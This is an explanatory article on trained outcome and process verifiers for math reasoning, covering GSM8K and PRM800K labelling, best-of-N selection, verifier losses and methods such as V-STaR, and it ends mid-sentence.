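# Trained Outcome and Process Verifiers for Reasoning Tasks

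## What a trained verifier does

A trained verifier is a machine-learning model that estimates whether a proposed solution to a problem is correct. It takes the problem and the solution, usually a few lines of written reasoning that end in an answer, and outputs a score, often a probability. It scores solutions without access to the correct answer.

Verifiers are useful because language models write partly at random. A model run ten times on one problem may give several different answers, some right and some wrong, and a verifier can pick which one to return. Developers also use verifiers to filter training data and to supply the reward when they train a model by trial and error. Much of the literature calls verifiers "reward models".

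*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2021) set the pattern that most later work follows. One model generated 100 solutions to each of several thousand grade-school word problems from the GSM8K dataset, and a second model, the verifier, learned from them to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. For each new problem, the first model generated another 100 solutions, and the verifier selected the one it scored as most likely to be correct.

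### One problem, three candidate solutions

One of the sample problems in that paper concerns a kennel with three German Shepherds and two bulldogs. A shepherd eats 5 kilograms of food a day and a bulldog eats 3. How much food do the dogs need for a week? The reference answer, which comes with the problem, is 147 kilograms. Here are three candidate solutions:

- **Candidate A.** The shepherds eat 3 × 5 = 15 kg a day. The bulldogs eat 2 × 3 = 6 kg a day. Together that is 15 + 6 = 21 kg a day. In a week they eat 21 × 7 = 147 kg.
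- **Candidate B.** A shepherd eats 5 × 7 = 35 kg a week. A bulldog eats 3 × 7 = 21 kg a week. Together the dogs eat 35 + 21 = 56 kg.
- **Candidate C.** There are 3 shepherds and 7 days in a week, so the dogs eat 3 × 7 = 21 kg a day. In a week they eat 21 × 7 = 147 kg.

Solutions A and B paraphrase ones that OpenAI's models generated in 2021. Solution C is invented. It multiplies the number of dogs by the number of days, labels the result as kilograms, and gets the right number by luck.

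The model that writes the candidates is the *generator*, and the model that scores them is the *verifier*. Training a verifier requires labels. A *final-answer label* marks a whole solution right or wrong by comparing its answer with the reference, and a short program can produce millions of these for almost nothing. A *step label* judges one step of the reasoning, usually as "correct" or "incorrect". Step labels are harder to get because a person or a model has to read each step. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu et al., 2026) gives PRM800K, a large collection of human step labels, as the representative early example.

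An *outcome verifier* learns from final-answer labels, and a *process verifier* learns to score each step. Papers usually call them outcome reward models (ORMs) and process reward models (PRMs). If each kind learned its labels perfectly, their scores for the kennel problem would look like this:

| Candidate | Final-answer label | Step labels | Perfect outcome verifier | Perfect process verifier |
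|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (147) | right | all four correct | high | high throughout |
| B (56) | wrong | correct, correct, incorrect | low | high until the last step |
| C (147) | right | incorrect from the first step | high | low throughout |

The table marks the second step of C as incorrect, even though 21 × 7 is 147, because it follows an earlier mistake. This is the convention in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), where annotators found the first major mistake and every step from there on counted as incorrect.

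In theory, the two kinds of verifier should score C differently. In practice, an outcome verifier may well give C a low score too, because reasoning like C's mostly leads to wrong answers, and a model that has learned this pattern will apply it even when the answer happens to be right. Cobbe and colleagues show an example in which their verifier gave a low score to a solution with a right answer and a faulty explanation. That score counts as an error under the final-answer label, though most teachers would also mark the solution down.

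How often real generators produce solutions like C depends heavily on the problems. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) read 105 right-answer solutions to GSM8K problems by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model of that year. The reasoning was valid in 96 and invalid in 6, and the other 3 belonged to a problem whose reference answer was wrong. Hard geometry looks much worse. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, Yue and Qu (2026) had GPT-5.4 examine 195 right-answer solutions by a small model, and it found only 12 of them supported by the given premises. This count doesn't estimate how common valid reasoning is, because the researchers selected the solutions by a fixed rule, and about 12% of the rejections depended on facts about the geometric figure that the text didn't specify. Still, a right answer is clearly weaker evidence of good reasoning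 on these geometry problems than on GSM8K.

### From many samples to one answer

The *solve rate* is the share of a generator's samples that are correct, where "correct" nearly always means that the final answer matches. If A, B and C are all the samples, the generator's solve rate on the kennel problem is two in three. *Coverage*, also written pass@N, is the share of problems for which at least one of N samples is correct. The kennel problem is covered, and would be even if only one sample in a thousand gave the correct answer, 147.

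Two common methods select a single answer from a pool of samples. *Majority vote* returns the most frequent final answer and needs no verifier. With A, B and C, it returns 147, by two votes to one. *Best-of-N* returns the sample that the verifier scores highest. Suppose that in a pool of ten samples, six end in 56, three end in other wrong answers, and one is candidate A, which is correct. Majority vote returns 56, but best-of-10 returns the correct answer if the verifier scores A highest. The main advantage of a verifier over majority vote is that it can select a correct solution even when correct solutions are rare.

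A verifier can pick a correct answer only if at least one of the N samples is correct. If each sample is independently correct with probability *p*, the chance of this, called coverage, is 1 − (1 − *p*)^N. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved competition problems from the MATH dataset 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten samples would give 96% coverage. Actual coverage was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. That is still more than double the average solve rate, and coverage kept climbing with more samples.

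A system that returns one random sample is right as often as the average solve rate. A system that always finds a correct sample when one exists is right as often as coverage, and no method of choosing can beat that, since it can only return what is in the pool. Iyengar writes the same point as a product:

P(success) = P(a correct candidate exists) × P(it is selected, given that it exists)

The generator and the number of samples determine the first factor, and the verifier affects the second. The most a verifier can gain is therefore the difference between single-sample accuracy and coverage, and in practice it gains only part of that. On the 441 geometry problems of Yue and Qu, single-sample accuracy was 24.2% and coverage at 16 samples was 68.9%, a difference of almost 45 points. Best-of-16 with a trained verifier reached 36.5%. Majority vote reached 33.6% without a verifier, so the verifier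 added about 3 points. Weighting each sample's vote by its verifier score raised accuracy to 38.0%.

### Reference checkers, prompted judges and proof checkers

People use the word "verifier" for several other things, and evidence about one of them often doesn't carry over to a trained verifier.

The program that produces final-answer labels is a reference checker. It compares a candidate's answer with the known one and needs no learning to do so. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, describe how developers use such rule-based checks as the reward in reinforcement learning, and note the obvious limit: somebody must already have the answer. A reference checker also accepts candidate C every time. Some reference checkers are language models, which muddies things further. In the grading pipeline of *An Investigation of Robustness of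 LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), every judge holds the reference answer, the model solution or both, which makes its task easier than the solver's. High accuracy under those conditions says little about a verifier that has only the problem and the candidate. (The formal definition that Liu and colleagues give lets a reward model take the reference answer as an optional input, so it pays to check which sort a given paper means.)

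A general-purpose chatbot acts as a prompted judge when someone asks it whether candidate B is right. It relies on whatever it learned in general training, whereas developers train a verifier on labelled solutions. Yue and Qu used both. Their verifier was a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 31,701 solutions with final-answer labels, and they prompted GPT-5.4 to critique the reasoning. The distinction is harder to see with *generative verifiers*, which write out their checking before they give a verdict. They look just like prompted judges from the outside, but they are trained verifiers because they were trained on labelled examples of checking.

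A proof checker is a program, such as Lean, that accepts a proof in a formal language only if every inference follows from the rules. A learned process verifier only estimates whether a step is right. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a programmatic check as "checked rather than predicted". A trained verifier has little to do where such a checker exists, and Brown and colleagues found that on formal proofs every gain in coverage also increased the number of problems solved. But Lean can't check candidate A until someone translates both the kennel problem and the solution into formal language, and if the problem is mistranslated, even a valid proof doesn't show that the solution to the original problem is correct.

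Unit tests, which run code on sample inputs, are also programs but give a weaker guarantee. Brown and colleagues looked at 122 programming-contest problems and found that solutions listed as correct failed the tests for 35 of them.

### Why checking might be easier than solving

Training a verifier depends on the hope that a model can recognise a correct solution more reliably than it can write one. Cobbe and colleagues assumed that verification is generally the simpler task, and there are decent reasons to think so.

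The clearest example of checking an answer being easier than finding one comes from computer science. A Hamiltonian cycle is a round trip that visits each town in a network exactly once. Checking a proposed trip only requires following it on the map, but finding one can, as far as anyone knows, require a search that becomes infeasible as the number of towns grows. Language models can show the same asymmetry. In an experiment in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), models learned to verify such cycles accurately without being able to produce them. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) calls this a computational gap and distinguishes it from factual gaps (recognising a name is easier than recalling it) and aesthetic gaps (one can admire Shakespeare without being able to write like him).

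*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) extends the argument to written reasoning. A solver has to find a complete series of valid deductions, whereas a checker is given the series and only needs to test each step.

This may carry over only partly to word problems. Another of the OpenAI samples has Jeff and Brad divide 100 dollars so that Jeff gets four times as much as Brad. If a candidate says that Jeff gets 80, a checker can subtract to find that Brad gets 20, then confirm that four times 20 is 80. An answer of 147 to the kennel problem can't be checked by putting it back into the problem. The checker has to work forward from the dogs and how much they eat, which means solving the problem again.

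The written steps often help a verifier, but in candidate B all the arithmetic is correct. A shepherd does eat 35 kilograms a week, a bulldog does eat 21, and 35 plus 21 is 56. The mistake is that the sum leaves out three dogs. To notice it, a verifier must go back to the problem and work out what the total should include. A verifier that misreads the problem the way the generator did will accept B.

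Brown and colleagues note that if models wrote nonsense and then guessed the right answer, checking a solution might be no easier than solving the problem from scratch. The sample they read by hand suggests that GSM8K solutions usually do contain reasoning that a verifier can use. Uesato and colleagues suspected that even for their outcome verifier, recognising correct steps was simpler than computing the answer internally, but they warned that this might be specific to the kind of problem.

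Direct comparisons of how well models check and solve can mean little unless they correct for the score a judge could get by giving every step the same verdict. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models judge the steps of their own solutions to difficult mathematics problems. On all but a few problems, the share of steps they judged correctly was higher than the share they had written correctly. But a judge that accepted every step would agree with the human annotators exactly as often as the steps were correct, so the two shares would be equal. A judge that rejected every step would score higher at checking than at solving wherever most steps were wrong. Davidson and colleagues correct for this in their own measure by subtracting the score a judge would get from always giving the more common verdict.

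### Two questions about any verifier

Whether checking is easier also depends on which generator wrote the solutions. A stronger generator makes fewer mistakes, but those that remain may be harder to spot, and perhaps only an equally strong verifier can spot them. Cobbe and colleagues found that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. They took this as a sign that the verifier might be using fairly coarse heuristics and not checking thoroughly. But they measured the number of problems solved, which a larger generator raises whatever the verifier does. To assess the verifier itself, one has to measure the share of correct solutions it accepts (its true positive rate) and the share of incorrect solutions it rejects (its true negative rate).

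A verifier may not work on solutions from a generator it has never seen. The OpenAI verifiers were trained on samples from a single generator and by default started as copies of it, so they may have learned to recognize only that model's mistakes. According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, many reward models lose accuracy when the subject, difficulty or format of the reasoning changes, which is some cause for concern. Developers often replace their generators, and if verifiers don't transfer, they have to collect new labels and retrain the verifier each time.

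## Training a verifier on final answers

Most outcome verifiers are still trained with some version of the procedure that Cobbe and colleagues published in 2021, though researchers have since changed many of the details. In that procedure, researchers fine-tune a generator on worked solutions, label its samples by whether the final answer is correct, and train a second model to predict the labels.

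### The GSM8K problems

GSM8K contains about 8,500 grade-school word problems, 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing. Each takes between two and eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve all of them. OpenAI paid freelancers, and later contractors of the data-labelling company Surge AI, to write the problems and solutions. It asked them to write the solutions in ordinary sentences and explain as much as possible. Other contractors then solved every problem again, and OpenAI fixed or discarded the problems where the answers differed. In a final check on a smaller subset, contractors still disagreed on 1.7% of the problems, so a small share of GSM8K is probably wrong or ambiguous.

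The problems were hard for the models of 2021. Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 models of several sizes and extrapolated from their scores. They estimated that a model would need 10^16 parameters, more than 50,000 times as many as the largest GPT-3, to solve 80% of the test problems, though they called the extrapolation naive. In *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Gao and Wang (2023) reached 84.7% with a 7-billion-parameter generator and an outcome verifier of about the same size.

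### Two passes for the generator

The generator was a GPT-3 model with either 6 billion or 175 billion parameters. Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned it on the human-written solutions for only two epochs, or passes through the training problems. They fine-tuned their baseline, which gives a single answer with no verifier, for twenty epochs.

They stopped training early to preserve coverage. In one experiment, they trained the 6-billion-parameter model for 100 epochs. Its accuracy with one guess per problem rose almost throughout, but its coverage with 100 guesses peaked within the first few epochs and then fell sharply. A model that sees the same solutions repeatedly becomes overconfident and puts nearly all its probability on one approach to a problem. Its hundred samples become near copies of each other, so they all fail if that approach is wrong.

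This leaves fewer problems with a correct candidate for the verifier to find at test time. It also makes the training data less useful, because a model can learn little about distinguishing correct solutions from incorrect ones when it sees a hundred near-identical solutions with the same label.

Two smaller choices also mattered. First, the generator had to write out its reasoning before the answer. When the researchers fine-tuned the 6-billion-parameter model to give the answer directly, its accuracy dropped from 20.6% to 5.2%. Second, because the models often made arithmetic errors, the researchers trained them to mark their calculations in a special notation, and a calculator program filled in the results. With fewer arithmetic errors, a larger share of the remaining mistakes were about which numbers to combine.

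### From labelled samples to a verifier

The generator sampled 100 solutions for each training problem, about 750,000 in total. The verifier was trained for one epoch on these solutions and their final-answer labels.

The verifier is a language model. At each position in a text, a language model computes a number, called a logit, for every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary, and uses these numbers to predict the next token. Cobbe and colleagues reserved one special token for the verifier and calculated its score at each position by multiplying that token's logit by one learned number and adding another. This "scalar head" adds two parameters to a model with billions.

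The other logits can still predict the next word, so the verifier can keep training as an ordinary language model at the same time. The researchers mixed the labelled samples with an equal amount of text from the human-written solutions, which meant repeating each human solution about 100 times. They used the unweighted sum of the two losses, and both were computed only on the solution tokens, not the question.

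### The loss and its minimiser

Let *x* be a problem and *y* a solution of *T* tokens. Let *r* be 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let V(x, y₁…yₜ) be the verifier's score after the first *t* tokens. The squared-error loss for one solution is

L = Σₜ (V(x, y₁…yₜ) − r)², summed over t = 1, …, T.

The target *r* is the same at every token, including the first, which looks odd when a solution starts well. Candidate B for the kennel problem begins with two correct calculations and goes wrong only at the end, but the verifier's target is 0 throughout. We can see what a model learns from such targets by looking at all the samples that begin the same way.

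Take the partial solution "A shepherd eats 5 × 7 = 35 kg a week". Suppose that *n* samples begin with exactly these words and that *k* of them go on to reach 147. The verifier has to give the same score *v* after these words in all *n* cases, because it hasn't seen what follows. Together they contribute

k(v − 1)² + (n − k)v²

to the loss. The derivative with respect to *v* is 2(nv − k), which is zero at v = k/n. If ten samples begin this way and three of them remember to count all the dogs, the best score is 0.3.

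As the number of samples grows, k/n approaches the probability that the generator, continuing from that point, reaches the right answer. This probability is called the *value* of the partial solution. Yu and colleagues prove that k/n minimizes squared error. The other common loss, cross-entropy, is −ln v when the answer is right and −ln(1 − v) when it is wrong, and setting its derivative to zero also gives k/n. Cobbe and colleagues tried both losses and found a negligible difference.

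An ideal verifier's score starts at the generator's solve rate on the problem, moves up or down as the solution unfolds, and settles at 0 or 1 once the final answer is written. In between, the score depends on which generator is writing the solution. A stronger generator that started from the same sentence about the shepherd might reach 147 nine times in ten, which would make the value 0.9 instead of 0.3, even though the sentence is equally true in both cases. A token-level outcome verifier therefore estimates how likely a partial solution is to reach the correct answer, not whether the steps so far are correct.

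Some of the scores that Cobbe and colleagues printed do move like this. On one correct solution, the verifier starts out uncertain and becomes more confident as the solution goes on, a pattern they attribute to the large share of wrong samples in its training data. Another solution starts well but then gives the total spent as $64 instead of adding $64, $16 and $8 to get $88. The score, which was already falling, then drops low enough to indicate high confidence that the solution is wrong. The verifier also misses errors, as when it approved a solution that subtracted $400 from the price of a diamond jewel even though the discount applied to a gold one.

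The derivation requires many samples that share the same beginning, but with 100 samples per problem, few will match word for word much beyond the first sentence. When a partial solution occurs only once, the score that minimises the training loss is exactly 0 or 1, and a large enough model could memorise it. A verifier gets near the true value only if it learns to treat similar passages in different problems alike. Overfitting is therefore the main danger, and most of the design choices that Cobbe and colleagues tested are relevant to it.

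### What the ablations showed

The first ablation, a rerun of the experiment with one ingredient changed, compared the token-level verifier with a solution-level verifier, which gives a single score to the whole solution. The solution-level verifier improved faster early in training but soon began to overfit. Although the token-level verifier had a harder and noisier task, it performed better by the end and was still improving late in training.

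Cobbe and colleagues suspect that scoring every token trains the model to judge the reasoning throughout, whereas a solution-level verifier can rely on memorising answers. This seems right to me given the incentives each method creates, and the kennel problem illustrates why.

Every correct sample for that problem ends in 147, so a verifier can fit the labels by learning that 147 is right, which is useless on any other problem. A token-level verifier also scores the tokens before the answer appears, where it has to rely on something other than 147.

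The dropout experiment supports this reading. Dropout switches off a random part of the network's internal signal (here 20%) at each training step, which makes memorising harder. With dropout, the solution-level verifier improved a lot and roughly matched the token-level one, which gained only slightly. Most of the advantage of token-level scoring therefore seems to come from its resistance to overfitting.

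Keeping the language-modelling loss gave better results than training on the labels alone. Starting the verifier from the generator's weights worked slightly better than starting from the original pretrained model. Cobbe and colleagues explain both results by saying that a model can better distinguish the generator's good solutions from its bad ones if it has learned how the generator writes.

### A small model with a verifier against a large one without

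On the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter generator with a verifier of the same size slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that gave one answer per problem. Cobbe and colleagues describe the improvement as roughly equal to the gain from making the model 30 times larger.

The small system's generator and verifier are each about 30 times smaller than the 175-billion-parameter model, but the system writes 100 solutions and scores each of them. If computation is proportional to parameters times tokens, 100 solutions at 6 + 6 billion parameters take about seven times as much computation as one solution at 175 billion. The verifier is a way to turn extra computation into accuracy without training a bigger model.

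When OpenAI announced the work, it compared its system, which solved 55% of the test problems, with a small sample of 9- to 12-year-olds, who scored 60% on a test from the same dataset.

When Cobbe and colleagues trained on small subsets of the problems, using a verifier to choose the best of 100 solutions gave no benefit over the fine-tuned model's single answer. The 175-billion-parameter verifiers needed fewer training problems to beat that single answer than the 6-billion-parameter ones did. The researchers again attribute the poor results on small datasets to memorised answers. They think a verifier trained on few problems learns the right answer to each one before it learns anything general about correct reasoning. If they are right, the verifier needs more problems rather than more samples per problem, since all the samples for one problem share the same right answer.

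### When a right answer hides faulty reasoning

In one GSM8K problem, a perfume company has 4 vanilla scents and 8 fruity ones. In one day it sells 5 of each vanilla scent and 2 of each fruity scent. How many more vanilla scents than fruity scents does it sell? It sells 4 × 5 = 20 vanilla and 8 × 2 = 16 fruity, so the answer is 4.

Cobbe and colleagues print a solution by the 6-billion-parameter generator that counts as correct under the final-answer rule even though it misstates the problem twice. It gives the total number of scents the company sold as 5 vanilla and 2 fruity. If those were the totals, the answer would be 3. But the solution then multiplies 5 by 4 and 2 by 8, and arrives at 20 − 16 = 4. The verifier ranked this solution first among the 100 candidates.

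This is a test problem, but the same rule produces the training labels. A solution like this one in the training data has a target of 1 at every token, including those in false sentences. The harm depends on how often the same mistake leads to a right answer elsewhere. The verifier learns an average over similar passages, so if a misreading usually ends in a wrong answer, its score stays low and a few labels of 1 have little effect. If the mistake reliably cancels out, it keeps receiving labels of 1, and collecting more labels only makes the verifier more confident. In that case the verifier correctly predicts right answers, but its score doesn't measure whether the reasoning is sound.

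Labels can err in the other direction too. Where the reference answer is wrong, every correct solution counts as a failure.

### Failed attempts over several rounds

Cobbe and colleagues collected all their samples from one fixed generator. In a separate line of work, generators improved themselves by repeatedly sampling solutions and fine-tuning on the ones with correct answers. These methods discarded the wrong solutions, but *V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) used them to train a verifier.

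In each round of V-STaR, the current generator writes 16 solutions to every training problem, and a program labels them right or wrong by final answer (or by unit tests, for programming problems). The right solutions go into the generator's training data, while all 16 go into the verifier's. The next generator is a fresh copy of the base model fine-tuned on the enlarged set of right solutions. After three rounds, V-STaR trains the verifier on all the solutions collected for it. As the generators improve, their mistakes become less obvious, so the verifier's later examples are harder.

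The verifier also learns differently. The researchers pair right and wrong solutions to the same problem and train with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that raises a model's probability of writing the preferred text. With y⁺ the right solution, y⁻ the wrong one, V(y|x) the probability that the verifier would write solution *y*, and G(y|x) the same probability under the starting model, the loss is

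−ln σ( β ln[V(y⁺|x) / G(y⁺|x)] − β ln[V(y⁻|x) / G(y⁻|x)] ).

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the verifier can move from its starting point. The verifier has no scalar head, so it ranks candidates by V(y|x), the probability it assigns to the full text of a solution. This score compares solutions but doesn't estimate the chance that any one of them is right. A problem on which every sample succeeds adds nothing to training, because there is no wrong solution to pair with a correct one.

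With LLaMA2 models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, choosing among 64 candidates, V-STaR beat earlier self-improvement and verifier methods by 6 to 17 percentage points in mathematics and 4 to 12 in programming. Part of that gain comes from the better generator. V-STaR also beat a version that drew all 48 samples per problem at once, which is a fairer test of whether repeated rounds help. On the programming problems, successive verifiers brought larger gains than successive generators, and a fourth round added only 0.3 points.

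Hosseini and colleagues also trained a verifier in the style of Cobbe and colleagues on the same data as a one-round DPO verifier. On GSM8K, it made poor use of candidates beyond the first four. The original OpenAI verifier kept improving up to 400 candidates before it declined, so this one looks like a weak version of the older method. This may be because Hosseini and colleagues trained only small add-on modules called LoRA adapters and left the rest of the network fixed. Their result supports DPO under that constraint but is weaker evidence about full fine-tuning.

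### Outcome verifiers in 2025 and 2026

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls outcome reward models "relatively niche" and notes that open-source tools support them poorly. The book's standard version still predicts the final-answer label at every token, but it uses cross-entropy instead of squared error and drops the language-modelling loss, which helped in 2021 but did not become common practice. Researchers also now use the name more loosely. Lambert would not count a model trained on pairs of right and wrong solutions as an outcome reward model, while others apply the term to any verifier that predicts whether a solution is correct.

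It remains unsettled whether to train verifiers on pairs or on single labels. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained 1.5-billion-parameter verifiers both ways on the same data and used their scores to weight the votes of 256 samples per problem. On four high-school mathematics competitions, the verifier trained on single labels reached 43.2%, the one trained on pairs 40.6%, and plain majority vote 39.7%. The gap between the two verifiers favors single labels, contrary to the V-STaR result, but it is suggestive at best because the spread on each figure is more than a point.

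The data used to train these verifiers has changed a lot since GSM8K. Reasoning models now write thousands of tokens, including false starts and revisions, before they answer. Wang and colleagues collected 14 such traces per problem from models of four sizes and cut each trace at four random points. The same 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote a new ending, called a *rollout*, from each cut, and a program checked its answer. This gave 56 rollouts per problem, about 2.5 million in all, each labelled right, wrong, or unfinished at the length limit.

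Because the same small model wrote every ending, the verifier minimises its loss by predicting the value under that model, which is the probability that the small model would reach a correct final answer from a given beginning. This holds even where a model with 32 billion parameters wrote the beginning.

Labelling by final answer has also become more laborious. Competition answers can be fractions or expressions, and a program has to recognise equivalent forms. Wang and colleagues began with 94,000 problems, removed those that had ambiguous or unparsable answers or that no model could solve without web access, and kept about 50,000. They then dropped roughly another 10% because all 56 rollouts failed on them. *TrajSelector* (2025) describes a similar automatic procedure that produced 133,000 labelled examples.

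Reinforcement learning provides labels with less extra work, because each run that rewards correct answers already produces many labelled solutions. Sareen, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Putting the Value Back in RL*, used these solutions to teach the model to verify while it was still learning to solve problems. They showed it a problem and a solution, asked whether the solution was correct, and trained it to answer "Yes" or "No". The score is the probability of "Yes". They call this a generative verifier, though it gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning. In their tests, training the model to give this one-word answer worked better than training a separate scalar head, both for verifying and for solving.

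Training one model to both solve and verify can make it worse at solving, at least with some training methods. Sareen and colleagues increased the weight on the verification loss under GRPO, a popular reinforcement-learning algorithm. Verification accuracy rose from about 50%, which is chance on their balanced test, to about 80%, but solving accuracy fell from about 54% to 35%. With a different algorithm, leave-one-out PPO, a moderate weight improved both.

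The token-level design has spread beyond mathematics. *KARL* (2026) describes agents that search for information and write up what they find. Its verifier is a 4-billion-parameter model trained on the agents' own attempts, with a cross-entropy loss at every token. The verifier's scores guide the agents while they work and help choose among their finished attempts.

Many newer outcome models write a critique before giving a verdict. Liu and colleagues list eight representative text-only models from 2025 and 2026 that judge whole responses. Seven of them write critiques first, although several learn from general chat preferences rather than final answers. The exception is AceMath, a mathematics verifier that outputs only a score and was trained on solutions from several language models. Other researchers now use AceMath instead of training their own verifier. For example, *Best-of-Majority*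 (2025) applies the 7-billion-parameter version to solutions by Qwen3-4B. *GenSelect* (2025), reviewing earlier work, says recent outcome verifiers continued to produce gains even as generators improved dramatically.

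## Labelling reasoning steps by hand

A final-answer label can't show where candidate B went wrong or that the perfume solution misread its problem. Someone has to read the steps to find that out. DeepMind researchers collected a small set of step labels in 2022, and OpenAI collected far more in 2023. The two teams gave their labellers different instructions, which affects what a verifier can learn from each dataset.

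### Marking the first major mistake

Uesato and colleagues used GSM8K problems. Each annotator saw the problem, the reference solution and a language model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake, if there was one. A step was a major mistake if it stated something incorrect, or if the solver would have to undo it to reach the right answer, for example because it committed the solution to a plan that couldn't work.

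Once an annotator has marked the first mistake in a solution, a program can label every step before it as correct and the rest as incorrect.

The researchers tested 91 candidate annotators on solutions where three of the researchers had agreed on the first major mistake. Candidates had to get at least three out of four right, and 21 passed. The 21 labelled three solutions per problem, but only for problems on which majority vote had given the wrong answer. This focused a limited budget on harder problems and still gave a mix of correct and incorrect solutions.

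The researchers collected duplicate labels for 20% of the problems. They discarded the work of four annotators who agreed with their colleagues less than 75% of the time, along with problems annotators had flagged as ambiguous. This removed about 20% of the data and left 1,560 solutions to 530 problems, with 9,856 step labels.

Annotators agreed about the first mistake on 92% of the remaining duplicates. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect), was 0.915. Both figures are slightly too high because the researchers had used the same duplicates to decide which annotators to remove.

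Agreement was much weaker on solutions with right answers. Annotators judged 200 of these from each of ten models and agreed 87% of the time on whether all the reasoning was correct. Kappa was only 0.34, because two annotators who each accepted 89% of solutions at random would agree about 80% of the time. Uesato and colleagues explain that a solution with a wrong answer often has a clear mistake, while mistakes in right-answer solutions can be subtler.

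In one example, a boat takes on 2 litres of water for every 10 feet that its owner rows. The solution uses 0.2 litres for every 10 feet and makes other mistakes, but still reaches the correct total of 16 litres. In another, an annotator rejected a solution because of a blank step before the final answer, though the researchers would have accepted it. Human labels are therefore least dependable on solutions with correct final answers, and final-answer labels can't reveal reasoning errors in those solutions.

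The researchers first asked annotators to correct the mistaken step as well, but this worked poorly. Some corrections gave the result of a calculation before the calculation itself, which is hard for a language model to imitate. Others stayed too close to the reference solution when the model was following a different but valid approach. The researchers also had no easy way to measure whether two annotators' corrections agreed.

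### How OpenAI built PRM800K

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) describes PRM800K, which contains about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The problems come from MATH and are considerably harder than GSM8K's. To get enough of them, the researchers moved 4,500 problems from the MATH test set into the training set and kept 500 for evaluation. Anyone who trains on PRM800K and evaluates on the original MATH test set will therefore be testing partly on training problems.

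A generator fine-tuned from GPT-4 supplied the solutions, and labellers rated each step positive, negative or neutral. They could see the correct final answer but no reference solution, because the researchers didn't want to bias them towards one approach.

In the first phase, labellers rated several alternative next steps at each point in a solution. If they rated all of them negative, they could write a better one. The solution then continued from a randomly chosen positive step, or from a neutral one if there were none. This was cumbersome because many alternatives were repetitive, and solutions often got stuck in a series of reasonable remarks that made little progress. The first phase produced only about 40,000 labels, or 5% of the total.

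For the second phase, the generator produced whole solutions in advance. Labellers read each one from the beginning and stopped at the first negative step. They worked through ten rounds of solutions.

Lightman and colleagues checked labelling quality with solutions in which they had already marked the steps that a labeller could reasonably call incorrect. Before the second phase, every labeller rated 30 of these and had to agree with the researchers at least 75% of the time. Each round included 10 to 20 more check problems among the ordinary ones. The researchers used the results to remove labellers whose work had declined too much and to write teaching material about common mistakes. The full release has 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. The figure of 800,000 excludes the check problems and the tasks that labellers couldn't complete.

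They stopped at the first wrong step for two reasons. First, without an easily checked final answer, a labeller can only tell whether a solution is correct by looking for its first mistake, so marking the location adds little work. Second, they wanted to compare outcome and process verifiers, and labels beyond the first mistake would have given the process verifier a larger advantage. When labelling stops there, both kinds of label give the same information about a correct solution, and the step labels for an incorrect one add only the position of the first mistake. Neither reason rules out that labels on later steps could be useful for training a verifier.

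*Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) tested how much label quality matters by flipping PRM800K step labels at random. Process verifiers that output only a score were highly sensitive to the flips, while generative verifiers were robust to them in mathematics. The experiment supports careful quality control, but it doesn't show how much a typical labelling mistake harms a verifier, because human errors probably cluster on steps that are hard to judge rather than occurring at random.

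### Two definitions of "neutral"

Lightman and colleagues define the neutral label in two ways. In the main text, it indicates ambiguity: the step may be subtly misleading, or a poor suggestion that is technically valid. In the appendix on labelling instructions, a neutral step is correct, reasonable, appropriate and easy to verify, but doesn't advance the solution. A positive step must also make progress, and every other step is negative. The same step can receive different labels under the two definitions:

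| Step | Main text | Appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and makes progress | positive | positive |
| Accurately restates the problem | positive | neutral |
| Subtly misleading | neutral | probably negative |

The instructions that labellers received are close to the appendix. One example asks for the last digit of 2^10000. Listing the last digits of 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on is useful at first, but somewhere between the sixth and tenth powers it becomes stalling, and labellers were told to stop giving it the top rating. The released data also fit this definition. In a solution about the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000, the first two steps state the goal and propose factoring both numbers. The labeller rated both steps neutral.

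Users of PRM800K who take "neutral" to mean "doubtful" and convert these labels to "incorrect" will train a verifier to penalise harmless steps. Converting them to "correct" is closer to what labellers meant, but it discards the information about whether a step makes progress. Lightman and colleagues trained their verifier on all three labels and counted neutral as positive when scoring solutions. Counting it as negative changed the share of problems solved by less than one percentage point. They measured this difference by ranking finished solutions. The choice could matter more if developers use the scores to reward individual steps.

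The appendix requires that labellers can easily verify any computation in a positive or neutral step, so a true statement that is hard to check counts as negative. A verifier trained on PRM800K therefore learns both whether a step is right and whether it is easy to check.

### Choosing convincing wrong solutions

Labelling errors that the verifier already detects gives it no new information. Lightman and colleagues therefore showed labellers mostly "convincing wrong-answer" solutions, which the current best process verifier rated highly but whose final answers were wrong. Unless the automatic grader had made a mistake, the verifier had misjudged at least one step in each. In every round of the second phase, the generator wrote new solutions, the verifier ranked them, and labellers read the highest-ranked wrong ones. The researchers then retrained the verifier on all the labels collected so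 far.

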